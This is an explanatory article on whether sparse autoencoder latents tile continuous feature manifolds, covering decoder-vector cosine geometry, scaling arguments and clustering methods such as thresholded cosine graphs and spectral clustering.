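# Geometric tests for manifold tiling among sparse autoencoder decoder vectors

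## What it means for latents to tile a manifold

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyse the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, a language model turns every piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers called an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry stands for one recognisable thing.

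That hope is harder to fulfil for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or the time of the week, because they have no natural list of separate values. An SAE may tile such a quantity, which means covering it with many dictionary entries that are each active on only a short stretch. Somebody who inspects the entries one at a time may never notice that they share a single variable. Several research groups have therefore looked for tiling in the geometry of the dictionary, by asking whether some of its vectors point in similar directions and trace out a curve or a ring. Researchers dispute whether geometry alone can reveal a tiling.

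### Sparse autoencoders and principal components

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry, or latent:

zᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here x is the activation vector, wᵢ is the direction to which latent i responds, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result is the latent's activation. It is zero on most inputs, and the latent "fires" on the rest. The decoder then builds the reconstruction:

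x̂ = b + z₁(x) d₁ + z₂(x) d₂ + … + z_N(x) d_N

Each dᵢ is a decoder vector of length one. It is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's activation. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first term. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest activations on each input and setting all others to zero. Activations in the formula above cannot be negative, so a latent can push the reconstruction along its decoder vector but never in the opposite direction, which matters for circles.

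Researchers compare two decoder vectors using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine similarity of 0.5 is a sign that two vectors are related.

The other standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first two or three directions gives a flat picture that one can plot. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) describes PCA as the linear autoencoder that preserves the most information for a given number of dimensions. Unlike PCA, which describes every point with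 the same few directions, an SAE can use different directions for different points.

### The two dimensions of a manifold

Suppose a model represents an angle θ, from 0° to 360°, by the point (cos θ, sin θ) in some plane of its activation space. As θ changes, the activation moves around a circle. This circle is an example of a feature manifold, a low-dimensional curve or surface on which a model's activations lie as one variable changes. No one has shown that real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition of a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats that definition as a working assumption and leaves open whether it holds.

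The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension, which Bhalla and colleagues often call the "ambient dimension", is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle specifies each point, and embedding dimension 2, because no straight line contains it. A helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 3, and a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3.

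In real models the gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension can be wider. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which it needs to predict where the next break falls. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a single twisting curve. The intrinsic dimension is 1, the count, and the embedding dimension is about 6. Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and placing all the counts on a straight line, which would make them too hard to tell apart.

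### Why one latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same model and found that a larger SAE often has several latents where a smaller one has a single latent, which they called feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

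Of the three latents, one fires mainly on letters within base64 strings, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary readable text. The split also matches a difference in what the model predicts. After a single digit, the model gives less weight to another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Nothing lies halfway between a letter and a digit, so this kind of splitting is hierarchical refinement, in which a general latent is replaced by latents for discrete subcategories with no continuous order among them. The hierarchy need not be a neat tree, since Bricken and colleagues found latents that merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

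In the line-break study, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents whose activation depends smoothly on the character count. The latents come from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that spans several layers. One latent fires at counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another at 45 to 65, and later latents cover progressively wider ranges. A latent's tuning curve is a plot of its activation against the value of the variable. The ten tuning curves rise and fall one after another, with two or three latents active at any count. Gurnee and colleagues then computed a restricted reconstruction, which is the SAE's output when every latent outside a chosen group is set to zero. The ten latents alone closely reproduced the curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near each decoder vector. In tiling, as in this example, many latents represent one manifold and each is active on a limited region of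 it.

The two readings differ over what lies between the latents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests continuity as the mark of a genuine manifold. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation. In contrast, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give dog breed as an example of a feature made up of alternatives, only one of which is present at a time. A small angle between latents doesn't distinguish the two cases, because latents of both kinds can point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues found small angles between related decoder vectors across their dictionaries, including the base64 ones, and suspected that latents point in nearly the same direction when they lead the model to predict nearly the same next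 words.

The idea that some splitting reflects a continuous variable goes back to 2023. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson discussed image models that detect curved lines. The orientation of a curve is an angle, so the possible orientations form a circle, and two neurons could encode an orientation as its sine and cosine. Earlier work had instead found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. That October, Bricken and colleagues took up the idea when discussing their SAE results. They suggested that features might be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", some of which would have no unique description as a finite set of one-dimensional features, and that this might explain why splitting continued as their dictionaries grew. They speculated about this in only a few sentences and did not include a test.

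In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) later showed why an SAE would behave this way. If a feature is simply present or absent, one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second doesn't reduce the loss further. On a circle, however, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. This worries them because latents used on a common manifold are not available for rarer features. They leave open whether SAEs trained on real models have this problem.

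Suppose that latents must reconstruct a circle with only one firing at a time, that the offset b is zero, and that the error may be at most a tenth of the radius. A latent whose decoder vector points at angle φ can reconstruct a point at angle θ with an error no smaller than the radius times the sine of the angle between them. Each latent therefore covers points within about 5.7° on either side, and 32 latents are needed to cover the circle. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number. If two latents can fire together with coefficients of any size and either sign, two perpendicular decoder vectors are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

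Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the general version. Suppose a feature occupies a flat space of dimension d and at most k latents fire on it at once. When k is smaller than d, an error of ε requires at least C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k) decoder vectors, where t is the length of the activation and C does not depend on ε. For the circle with k = 1, the exponent is 1, which agrees with the doubling above. Once k reaches d, d fixed vectors are enough. They say a feature splits at budget k when it needs more than k decoder vectors.

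The theorem applies only to features that fill a whole patch of directions within their flat space. A circle in a plane meets this condition, but a curve that winds through six dimensions, like the character count, does not. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that when a feature is spread evenly over all directions in its space, adding a decoder vector can lower the L1 loss even if the existing vectors already span the space. They do not extend this result to TopK.

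### Subspace capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling is one of two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call the alternative subspace capture. Let k be the embedding dimension of the manifold. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ_{i in S} zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

with any constant offset absorbed into the bias b. The same few latents serve every point, and only the sizes of their activations change along the way.

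Capturing the unit circle takes two latents. Since activations cannot be negative, two decoder vectors by themselves reach only the wedge between them, so the offset b is needed to reach the rest of the circle. If b is (−1, −1), d₁ and d₂ point along the first and second axes, and the activations are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, then the sum is exactly (cos θ, sin θ). Each latent fires everywhere except at one point. Engels and colleagues found a solution of this type when they trained an SAE with only two latents on a circle. It uses few latents but has a high L1 penalty, because the total activation averages 2, whereas a fine tiling can reproduce each point with a single activation close to 1.

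Bhalla and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for capture, which requires all the dictionary's vectors to be well separated. For a circle, every pair of decoder vectors must have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/3, and two of the vectors must span the circle's plane. If the reconstruction error is also small, an idealised encoder using that dictionary captures the circle. A dictionary that contains a fine tiling cannot meet this condition, because tiles 15° apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

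When an SAE uses more than k latents for a manifold, different latents can cover different regions. This tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the regions hardly overlap. Only one latent, or very few, fires at each point, and as the variable changes, one latent stops firing and the next starts. The number of latents depends on the length of the curve and how finely the SAE divides it, and can be far larger than k. In dilution, many redundant latents with overlapping regions fire together at each point. The set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold, and no group of k or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold.

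To make these descriptions measurable, Bhalla and colleagues record which latents fire on each input and fit an Ising model to the record. The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets and describes a collection of units that are each either on or off. It assigns every pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more than their overall firing rates and the behaviour of the other latents would lead one to expect, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For a group G of latents, the signed cohesion is

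ρ(G) = (pairs with positive coupling − pairs with negative coupling) ÷ (all pairs)

With a threshold τ between 0 and 1, the definitions are as follows.

- Subspace capture: G has about k latents, and ρ(G) ≥ τ. All of them fire together.
- Shattering: G has many more than k latents, and ρ(G) ≤ −τ. They exclude one another.
- Dilution: G has many more than k latents, and ρ(G) lies strictly between −τ and τ. Some pairs fire together and others exclude each other.

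These definitions are exact in form, but the user has to choose τ and decide what counts as "many more". Suppose 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, with positive couplings between immediate neighbours and negative ones between all other pairs. Then 24 of the 276 pairs are positive, so ρ is about −0.83, and the group counts as shattered under most choices of τ. If each latent instead has positive couplings with the four nearest on either side, ρ rises to about −0.30, and the group is diluted for τ = 0.5 but still shattered for τ = 0.25. Shattering and dilution are two ends of one scale, and a tiling's place on it depends on how much neighbours overlap. The size condition is also imprecise. The character-count latents look like a textbook tiling, yet there are ten of them in a space of about six dimensions, which is hardly "many more". The three definitions also leave out some cases,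 such as a large group whose members all fire together.

Evidence from real language models points to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of each manifold's variance a growing number of latents could explain. The share kept rising well past the embedding dimension before levelling off. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same work for general readers, gives an example from the temperature manifold, where a latent labelled as concerning cold weather fires at one end and a latent labelled as concerning extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate but incomplete, because neither describes temperature as a scale. Many latents can be involved. Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 that respond to the names of months in Mistral 7B, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the group's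 activation on those names.

### From a ring of vectors to a tiling

Searches for manifolds in a dictionary usually follow a procedure that Engels and colleagues devised. They group decoder vectors by cosine similarity, compute the restricted reconstruction for each group, and look at the result with PCA. They reason that if a model has a two-dimensional feature that does not break up into simpler ones, the SAE is likely to learn many latents in the same plane, because with just two, both would have to fire on every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Those latents will have high cosine similarity and will end up in one group. The procedure found rings of weekdays and months in two language models.

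Engels and colleagues were searching for multidimensional features, so finding a ring was enough for their purpose. The further conclusion that the latents behind the ring tile a manifold requires four premises.

1. *Tiles point in similar directions.* Otherwise a search by cosine similarity will not collect them in one group, and it will miss the tiling. Michaud and colleagues expect similarities close to 1 when many latents share a low-dimensional manifold. Bhalla and colleagues disagree, on the ground that latents for adjacent regions that do not overlap need not have similar decoder vectors.
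2. *The cluster describes a low-dimensional shape.* The vectors, or the reconstructions they produce, have to lie near a curve, a circle or a surface, and there must be enough of them for the shape to mean something. Any three points that are not on a straight line lie on a circle.
3. *Neighbouring latents fire on adjacent inputs.* A decoder vector gives the direction that a latent adds but not the occasions on which it fires. The order of the vectors around the ring has to match the order of the inputs, and to check this one needs the latents' activations on real data.
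4. *No other arrangement would look the same.* The first three premises describe what a tiling should look like, and a cluster can fit the description without being one. Latents for a few discrete categories may also have similar decoder vectors, and if the model happens to arrange the categories in a ring, with related ones side by side, they will match on shape and order as well, even though the model represents nothing in between.

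## What tiling predicts about the angles between decoder vectors

If training spreads n latents evenly around a circle, neighbouring decoder vectors are 360°/n apart. The first premise, that tiles point in similar directions, therefore holds only if n is large. The size of n depends on the sparsity penalty, the acceptable reconstruction error and what else in the data the latents must represent.

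### Why the penalty favours local latents

Consider points on a circle of radius 1 and dictionaries that reconstruct them exactly. The L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation, so the average total serves as each dictionary's cost. Two latents with an offset cost 2. Four latents that point in opposite pairs along two perpendicular axes need no offset, and a point at angle θ then costs |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27. With n evenly spaced latents and no offset, the cheapest exact code uses only the two latents on either side of the point, and the average cost is

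tan(π/n) ÷ (π/n)

This is 1.27 for n = 4, 1.05 for n = 8 and 1.006 for n = 24. Without an offset it cannot fall below 1, because unit vectors cannot add up to a point at distance 1 unless their coefficients total at least 1. The excess over 1 shrinks as 3.3/n², so almost all of the reduction comes from the first eight or so latents.

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on this circle for 20,000 steps with λ = 0.1. With two latents, the sparsity loss was 1.93, slightly below 2, presumably because the penalty shrinks the reconstruction. With ten latents, the offset was close to zero, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each point. The sparsity loss was 1.27 and 1.28 in two runs with different random seeds. The directions differed between the runs, as expected, since rotating the whole ring by any angle leaves the loss unchanged. Bhalla and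 colleagues suggest that this freedom helps explain why SAEs trained twice on the same data often learn different latents.

A total activation of 1.27 per unit of reconstruction is well above the 1.03 that ten evenly spaced vectors allow. Broad tuning curves would explain the difference. If the encoder subtracts no threshold, each latent fires on the whole half of the circle that faces it. On average, such a latent adds at least 4/π (about 1.27) to the total activation for every unit it contributes to the reconstruction, however many latents there are. The experiment shows that ten latents need less total activation than two, but four would have given the same reduction.

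Dalili and Mahdavi explain why an extra latent helps even when the existing ones already span the space. Their analysis allows activations of either sign and gives every input its optimal code. Suppose the dictionary has one decoder vector along each axis of the plane. The penalty makes the optimal code fall short by λ along each axis, so a point in the upper right quadrant is left with an error of length λ√2 along the diagonal. If we add a latent that points along the diagonal, a small activation s adds λs to the penalty but reduces the reconstruction term by about λ√2·s, so using the latent lowers the loss. The argument holds in two or more dimensions, and for any new direction in the space other than the axes, provided λ is not too large.

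They also consider a dictionary whose spare latents are exact copies of the axes. Turning one copy towards the diagonal by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. On a feature that fills its space evenly, spare latents should therefore point in different directions rather than remain duplicates.

None of this carries over directly to TopK, which doesn't penalize the size of activations, so the tiling depends instead on how many latents can be active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a pool of 256, and counted the latents that supplied 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With 64 latents active per input, a feature of dimension 4 took about 8 latents and one of dimension 16 took about 32, or two per dimension, as if the latents formed opposite pairs. Halving the limit to 32 active latents hardly changed the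 count at dimension 4. At dimension 16, the count rose to 647 and the share of variance explained fell from 93% to 47%, because the lower limit allowed an average of only eight active latents per feature, too few for 16 dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar dependence with 48 synthetic manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices. Subspace capture was best when about four latents could fire on each input. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing more led to dilution.

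### The cosines of an ideal ring

In a ring of n evenly spaced decoder vectors, two vectors j steps apart have cosine similarity cos(2πj/n). For neighbours this is 0.62 in a ring of 7, 0.87 in a ring of 12 and 0.97 in a ring of 24. In the ring of 7, only neighbours are similar, since vectors two steps apart have a cosine of −0.22 and vectors three steps apart −0.90. A search by cosine similarity can collect such a ring only by linking each vector to its neighbours and following the chain around.

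Real rings are usually easier to collect, because their members also share a direction. When Engels and colleagues ran PCA on the restricted reconstructions of their weekday, month and year clusters, the first component was an "intensity" direction that measured how strongly the feature was present. The ring appeared in later components and widened with intensity, so they describe the shape as a cone.

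Suppose, then, that every decoder vector has the same component of length a along a direction perpendicular to the ring's plane. Decoder vectors have length one, so the part in the plane has squared length 1 − a², and the cosine between vectors j steps apart is

a² + (1 − a²) cos(2πj/n)

With a² = 0.5, the three cosines in the ring of 7 rise to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, so all are now positive. The table gives the neighbour cosines for both cases. Its last column shows the largest error, as a fraction of the radius, when a flat ring reconstructs a circle with only one latent firing at a time.

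| Vectors in the ring | Angle between neighbours in the plane | Neighbour cosine, no shared part | Neighbour cosine, a² = 0.5 | Largest error with one latent active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The cosines between all pairs of vectors form an n × n cosine matrix, whose eigenvalues summarise the shape of the whole ring. Each eigenvalue is the amount of the vectors' combined squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues add up to n. To find them, one looks for lists of n numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant. A ring of at least three vectors has three such lists with non-zero constants.

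- The list 1, 1, …, 1. Cosines at evenly spaced angles add up to zero, so only the shared part survives, and each row of the matrix gives na².
- The list cos(2πk/n), for k = 1 to n. The shared part now cancels, and the rest of the matrix multiplies the list by n(1 − a²)/2.
- The list sin(2πk/n). By the same calculation, the constant is again n(1 − a²)/2.

These three values add up to n, so the others are zero. For n = 7 and a² = 0.5, the spectrum is 3.5, 1.75, 1.75 and four zeros. Seven discrete siblings with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair would instead have one eigenvalue of 4 and six of 0.5. Subtracting the average vector first, as PCA does, removes the eigenvalue that comes from the shared component and leaves the two equal ones.

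The pattern of one value followed by an equal pair is fragile. When a² is exactly 1/3, all three values are equal, just as they are for vectors spread evenly over a sphere. If the vectors cluster on two opposite sides of the ring, the two values in the pair become unequal.

Real manifolds also bend out of their plane. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, 2025) re-examined the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B and found that both move back and forth along a third principal component, which the usual two-dimensional plot hides. The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues studied needs six dimensions, so decoder vectors placed along it would have about six large eigenvalues.

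Bending also lowers the neighbour cosines. For example, a closed curve can go round three equal circles in perpendicular planes at the same time, once round the first, twice round the second and three times round the third. Twelve evenly spaced vectors on this curve have a neighbour cosine of 0.46, compared with 0.87 on a plain circle. Their cosine matrix has six nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 2, whereas the matrix for the plain circle has two, each equal to 6.

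A local rule still holds when the manifold bends. Modell and colleagues hypothesize that, for nearby values of a variable, the cosine similarity between the model's representations falls as the distance between the values grows. They prove that the length of a path along the manifold is then proportional to the length of the corresponding path in the variable itself. For the ring above, the constant of proportionality is √(1 − a²), the radius of the circle. The hypothesis does not restrict cosines between representations of distant values. It is also about the model's representations, so it applies to decoder vectors only if they lie close to the manifold. Modell and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity penalty makes them do so, and that this causes much of the feature splitting seen in SAEs.

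### How many latents a manifold receives

Reading the last column of the table in reverse gives the number of latents needed to keep the error within a given limit. If one latent fires at a time and the error may be at most a fraction ε of the radius, neighbours in the ring with the fewest latents that meets this limit have a cosine of about 1 − 2ε². An error of a tenth of the radius requires a cosine of 0.98, while an error of half the radius permits 0.5. Tiling therefore predicts high cosines between neighbours only if it is accurate, since neighbours in a crude tiling can be nearly perpendicular.

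The covering theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi extends this reasoning to features of dimension d with up to k latents active at once, and it rests on a counting argument. Any k decoder vectors span a flat space of at most k dimensions. Within an error of ε, that space reaches only a thin band of the directions the feature can take, and the band's share of all directions is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k), where t is the length of the activation. A dictionary of N vectors contains at most kN^k groups of this size. The bands can cover the feature only if N^k is at least proportional to (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound

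N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The exponent matters more than the constant C. With one active latent, the exponent is 1 for a circle and 2 for a feature that fills a patch of directions in three dimensions. An exponent of 2 means that halving the error quadruples the number of vectors. If a second latent can also fire on the three-dimensional feature, the exponent drops from 2 to 1/2.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared the theorem with a real feature, the part of GPT-2's activations that represents dates and times. They reconstructed each example using only the best-fitting of N decoder vectors, and recorded the largest error across all examples. The feature occupies about 10 dimensions, so the theorem predicts that error scales as N^(−1/9), which means doubling the number of vectors would lower it by only about 7%. The measured error also fell slowly as N grew. They fitted the height of the theoretical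 line to the data, so the comparison tests only the slope.

How many latents a manifold receives also depends on competition from other features. Michaud and colleagues show circles tiled by 4, 8 and 24 latents, and then model how training would divide N latents among many features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α makes features become rare more quickly. A feature with n latents has a loss proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added.

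The best division gives each latent to the feature where it lowers the total loss most. The number of latents on feature i is then proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If α is smaller than β, the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^(1/γ), because the common manifolds take a fixed share of all new latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

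They acknowledge that their estimates of the two exponents are rough. For β, they trained SAEs with 100 to 10,000 latents on hollow spheres and measured about 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. For α, one guess, based on published scaling laws for language models, is 0.07 to 0.34. Another is based on the firing frequencies of real latents, which fall with rank to the power of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the power is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime.

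Another result in the same paper is stronger evidence against fine tiling. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, so that a circle became a flat ring, the loss stopped falling once a feature of dimension d had about 2d latents. They suggest that the SAE had learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis. The loss levelled off in this way with both ordinary ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold below which its activation is set to zero.

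The form of the encoder probably explains this. On a circle of fixed radius, a latent can have a narrow tuning curve because the encoder subtracts a threshold that only points close to the latent's direction exceed. When the radius varies, the same threshold is too high for short vectors and too low for long ones. Without a threshold, each latent fires on half the circle, and four latents already reach the minimum penalty of 4/π.

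Michaud and colleagues regard varying radius as the more realistic case, and cite Engels and colleagues' weekday rings, whose radius varies with intensity. But those rings form a cone, so they also have a shared component that grows with the radius. An encoder direction that points partly away from this component subtracts more from strong inputs than from weak ones. This acts as a threshold that rises with the radius, making narrow tuning curves possible at every radius. The synthetic shapes in the experiment were all centred on the origin and had no shared component, so the results don't show whether SAEs would tile a cone.

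### Nearest neighbours in trained dictionaries

For comparison, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions equals one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. This is 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.016 in Mistral 7B, which has 4,096. The closest match in a large dictionary will have a higher cosine, roughly 0.16 for the nearest of 24,576 random vectors in GPT-2 small. Even in a ring of seven, neighbors have a cosine of 0.62, which is far higher.

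Real decoder vectors are not random, though, and they easily exceed this baseline. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in several SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The cosines were much higher than for random vectors, but few were extremely high. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97. In one such SAE, with about 262,000 latents, the neighbour in every one of these pairs was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens of text. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold and then lost one latent of each pair because the two were too close together.

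This is evidence against huge numbers of latents piling up on a few manifolds, but much weaker evidence against modest tilings. A flat ring needs at least 26 vectors before the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 0.97, and a ring with a² = 0.5 needs 19. A ring of seven weekday latents or twelve month latents would therefore go undetected at that threshold.

The clusters that Dalili and Mahdavi examined in two published SAEs do not look like fine rings either. For every cluster of more than three decoder vectors, they divided the number of vectors by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. A flat ring of 24 vectors would score 12, and five mutually perpendicular vectors, which share no structure, would score 1.25. The median was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. These medians don't rule out a few real rings, but most groups of similar decoder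 vectors evidently have some other explanation.

Very high cosines are more common in an SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. A meaningful fraction of its 7,680 latents had a nearest neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. This could be fine tiling, but they point out that the latents may be duplicates, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish the two. Two identical latents can split an activation without changing the total, so the L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates. Changing a duplicate's direction could lower the loss if the feature is a circle, but not if the feature has a single direction.

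## Finding candidate clusters of decoder vectors

To test whether some decoder vectors form a ring, researchers first have to pick those vectors out of a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. They do this with clustering algorithms, most of which use only the angles between vectors. If the algorithm splits a ring or merges it with unrelated latents, later tests may not detect the ring.

### The thresholded cosine graph

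Engels and colleagues base their search on a simple method that treats each latent as a node in a graph.

1. Join every pair of latents by an edge, and label the edge with the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.
2. Delete every edge whose cosine is below a threshold T.
3. Make each connected component a cluster. Two latents belong to the same component if a path of remaining edges leads from one to the other.

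Engels and colleagues expect the sparsity penalty to spread a two-dimensional feature over many similar latents, so the edges between those latents would remain after the cutoff. They conclude that one cluster is likely to equal the feature. They also conclude that different clusters span nearly perpendicular spaces, because vectors in different clusters have cosines below T.

The claim about perpendicular spaces does not hold in general. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, a third vector in their plane, at right angles to their average, has cosines of 0.22 and −0.22 with them. A threshold of 0.5 puts the third vector in a different cluster, even though it lies in the plane that the first two span. The method also deletes the edge between two opposite vectors, even though they lie on the same line. Elsewhere in the paper, Engels and colleagues prove a bound on how far two such spaces can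 overlap, but it also requires the vectors within each group to be nearly perpendicular to each other, and the members of a cosine cluster are not. For groups of seven vectors, the bound is informative only if every cosine is smaller than 1/14 in absolute value.

The SAE may not learn many latents, because on a flat circle, four latents in two opposite pairs already achieve most of the possible saving in total activation. Neighbours in that arrangement have a cosine of 0, so the graph would contain no cluster. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B tend more towards local latents, because their penalty uses an exponent of 1/2 where L1 uses 1. Under L1, two latents with activation 0.5 incur the same penalty as one with activation 1. With the smaller exponent, the pair incurs a larger penalty, so training favours codes in which a single latent has most of the activation.

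Even when there are many latents, the ring ends up in one cluster only if enough edges between neighbours meet the cosine cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps edges between vectors up to 60° apart. A flat ring of seven stays in one cluster because its neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. In a flat ring of five, neighbours are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so the ring splits into five separate latents. Neighbours in a flat ring of six are exactly at the cutoff.

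Even a ring of five vectors passes the cutoff if they share a component whose squared length a² is at least about 0.28. An unevenly spaced ring stays connected as a chain if only one gap is wider than 60°, but two such gaps split it into two clusters.

### Chaining

A cluster that matches a feature must also exclude latents from other features, but connected components do not guarantee this. Suppose a weekday latent and a month latent have perpendicular decoder vectors, and a latent for dates in general points halfway between them. It has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so at a cutoff of 0.5 it joins the weekdays and the months into one cluster. Statisticians call this chaining. At that cutoff, a chain of three edges can connect a vector to its opposite.

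Requiring every pair in a cluster to exceed the cutoff would prevent chaining, but it would also rule out flat rings, because vectors on opposite sides of a ring have cosines close to −1. Any method that collects a ring by following similar neighbours may therefore also collect latents that don't belong to it.

Engels and colleagues suggest hierarchical clustering with single linkage as a possible improvement. It starts with every latent in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the most similar pair. If merging stops when no remaining pair reaches the threshold T, the clusters are exactly the connected components of the thresholded graph. One run would therefore give the clusters for every threshold, but chaining would remain.

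The damage depends on how clearly the dictionary separates into groups, and some evidence suggests that the separation is often unclear. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps the dictionary vectors of an SAE trained on the image network Inception-v1 using UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping nearby points together where possible. The map shows structure within families such as curve detectors, but no obvious borders between families. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports no meaningful clustering in the decoder matrices of SAEs trained on text embeddings. Both results concern whole dictionaries, and a ring of seven latents could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

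### Spectral clustering in GPT-2

Spectral clustering is less vulnerable to chaining because it uses all the similarities at once. The aim is to divide the latents into groups with as much internal similarity as possible. *Robust and efficient multi-way spectral clustering* (Damle, Minden and Ying, 2016) explains that finding the best division exactly is computationally hard, but the problem becomes easy if partial membership is allowed. The leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix then give the solution.

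The algorithm computes about one eigenvector per cluster and uses each latent's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates. It then groups the latents with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. A single latent between two large groups adds little to the similarity between them, so the algorithm can usually separate the groups. The user has to choose the number of clusters instead of a cutoff.

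Engels and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic points in ten dimensions, each drawn with equal probability from one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points, and every latent still in use aligned almost exactly with one of the two planes. Spectral clustering with the number of clusters set to two then separated the latents of the two circles perfectly, and the restricted reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly.

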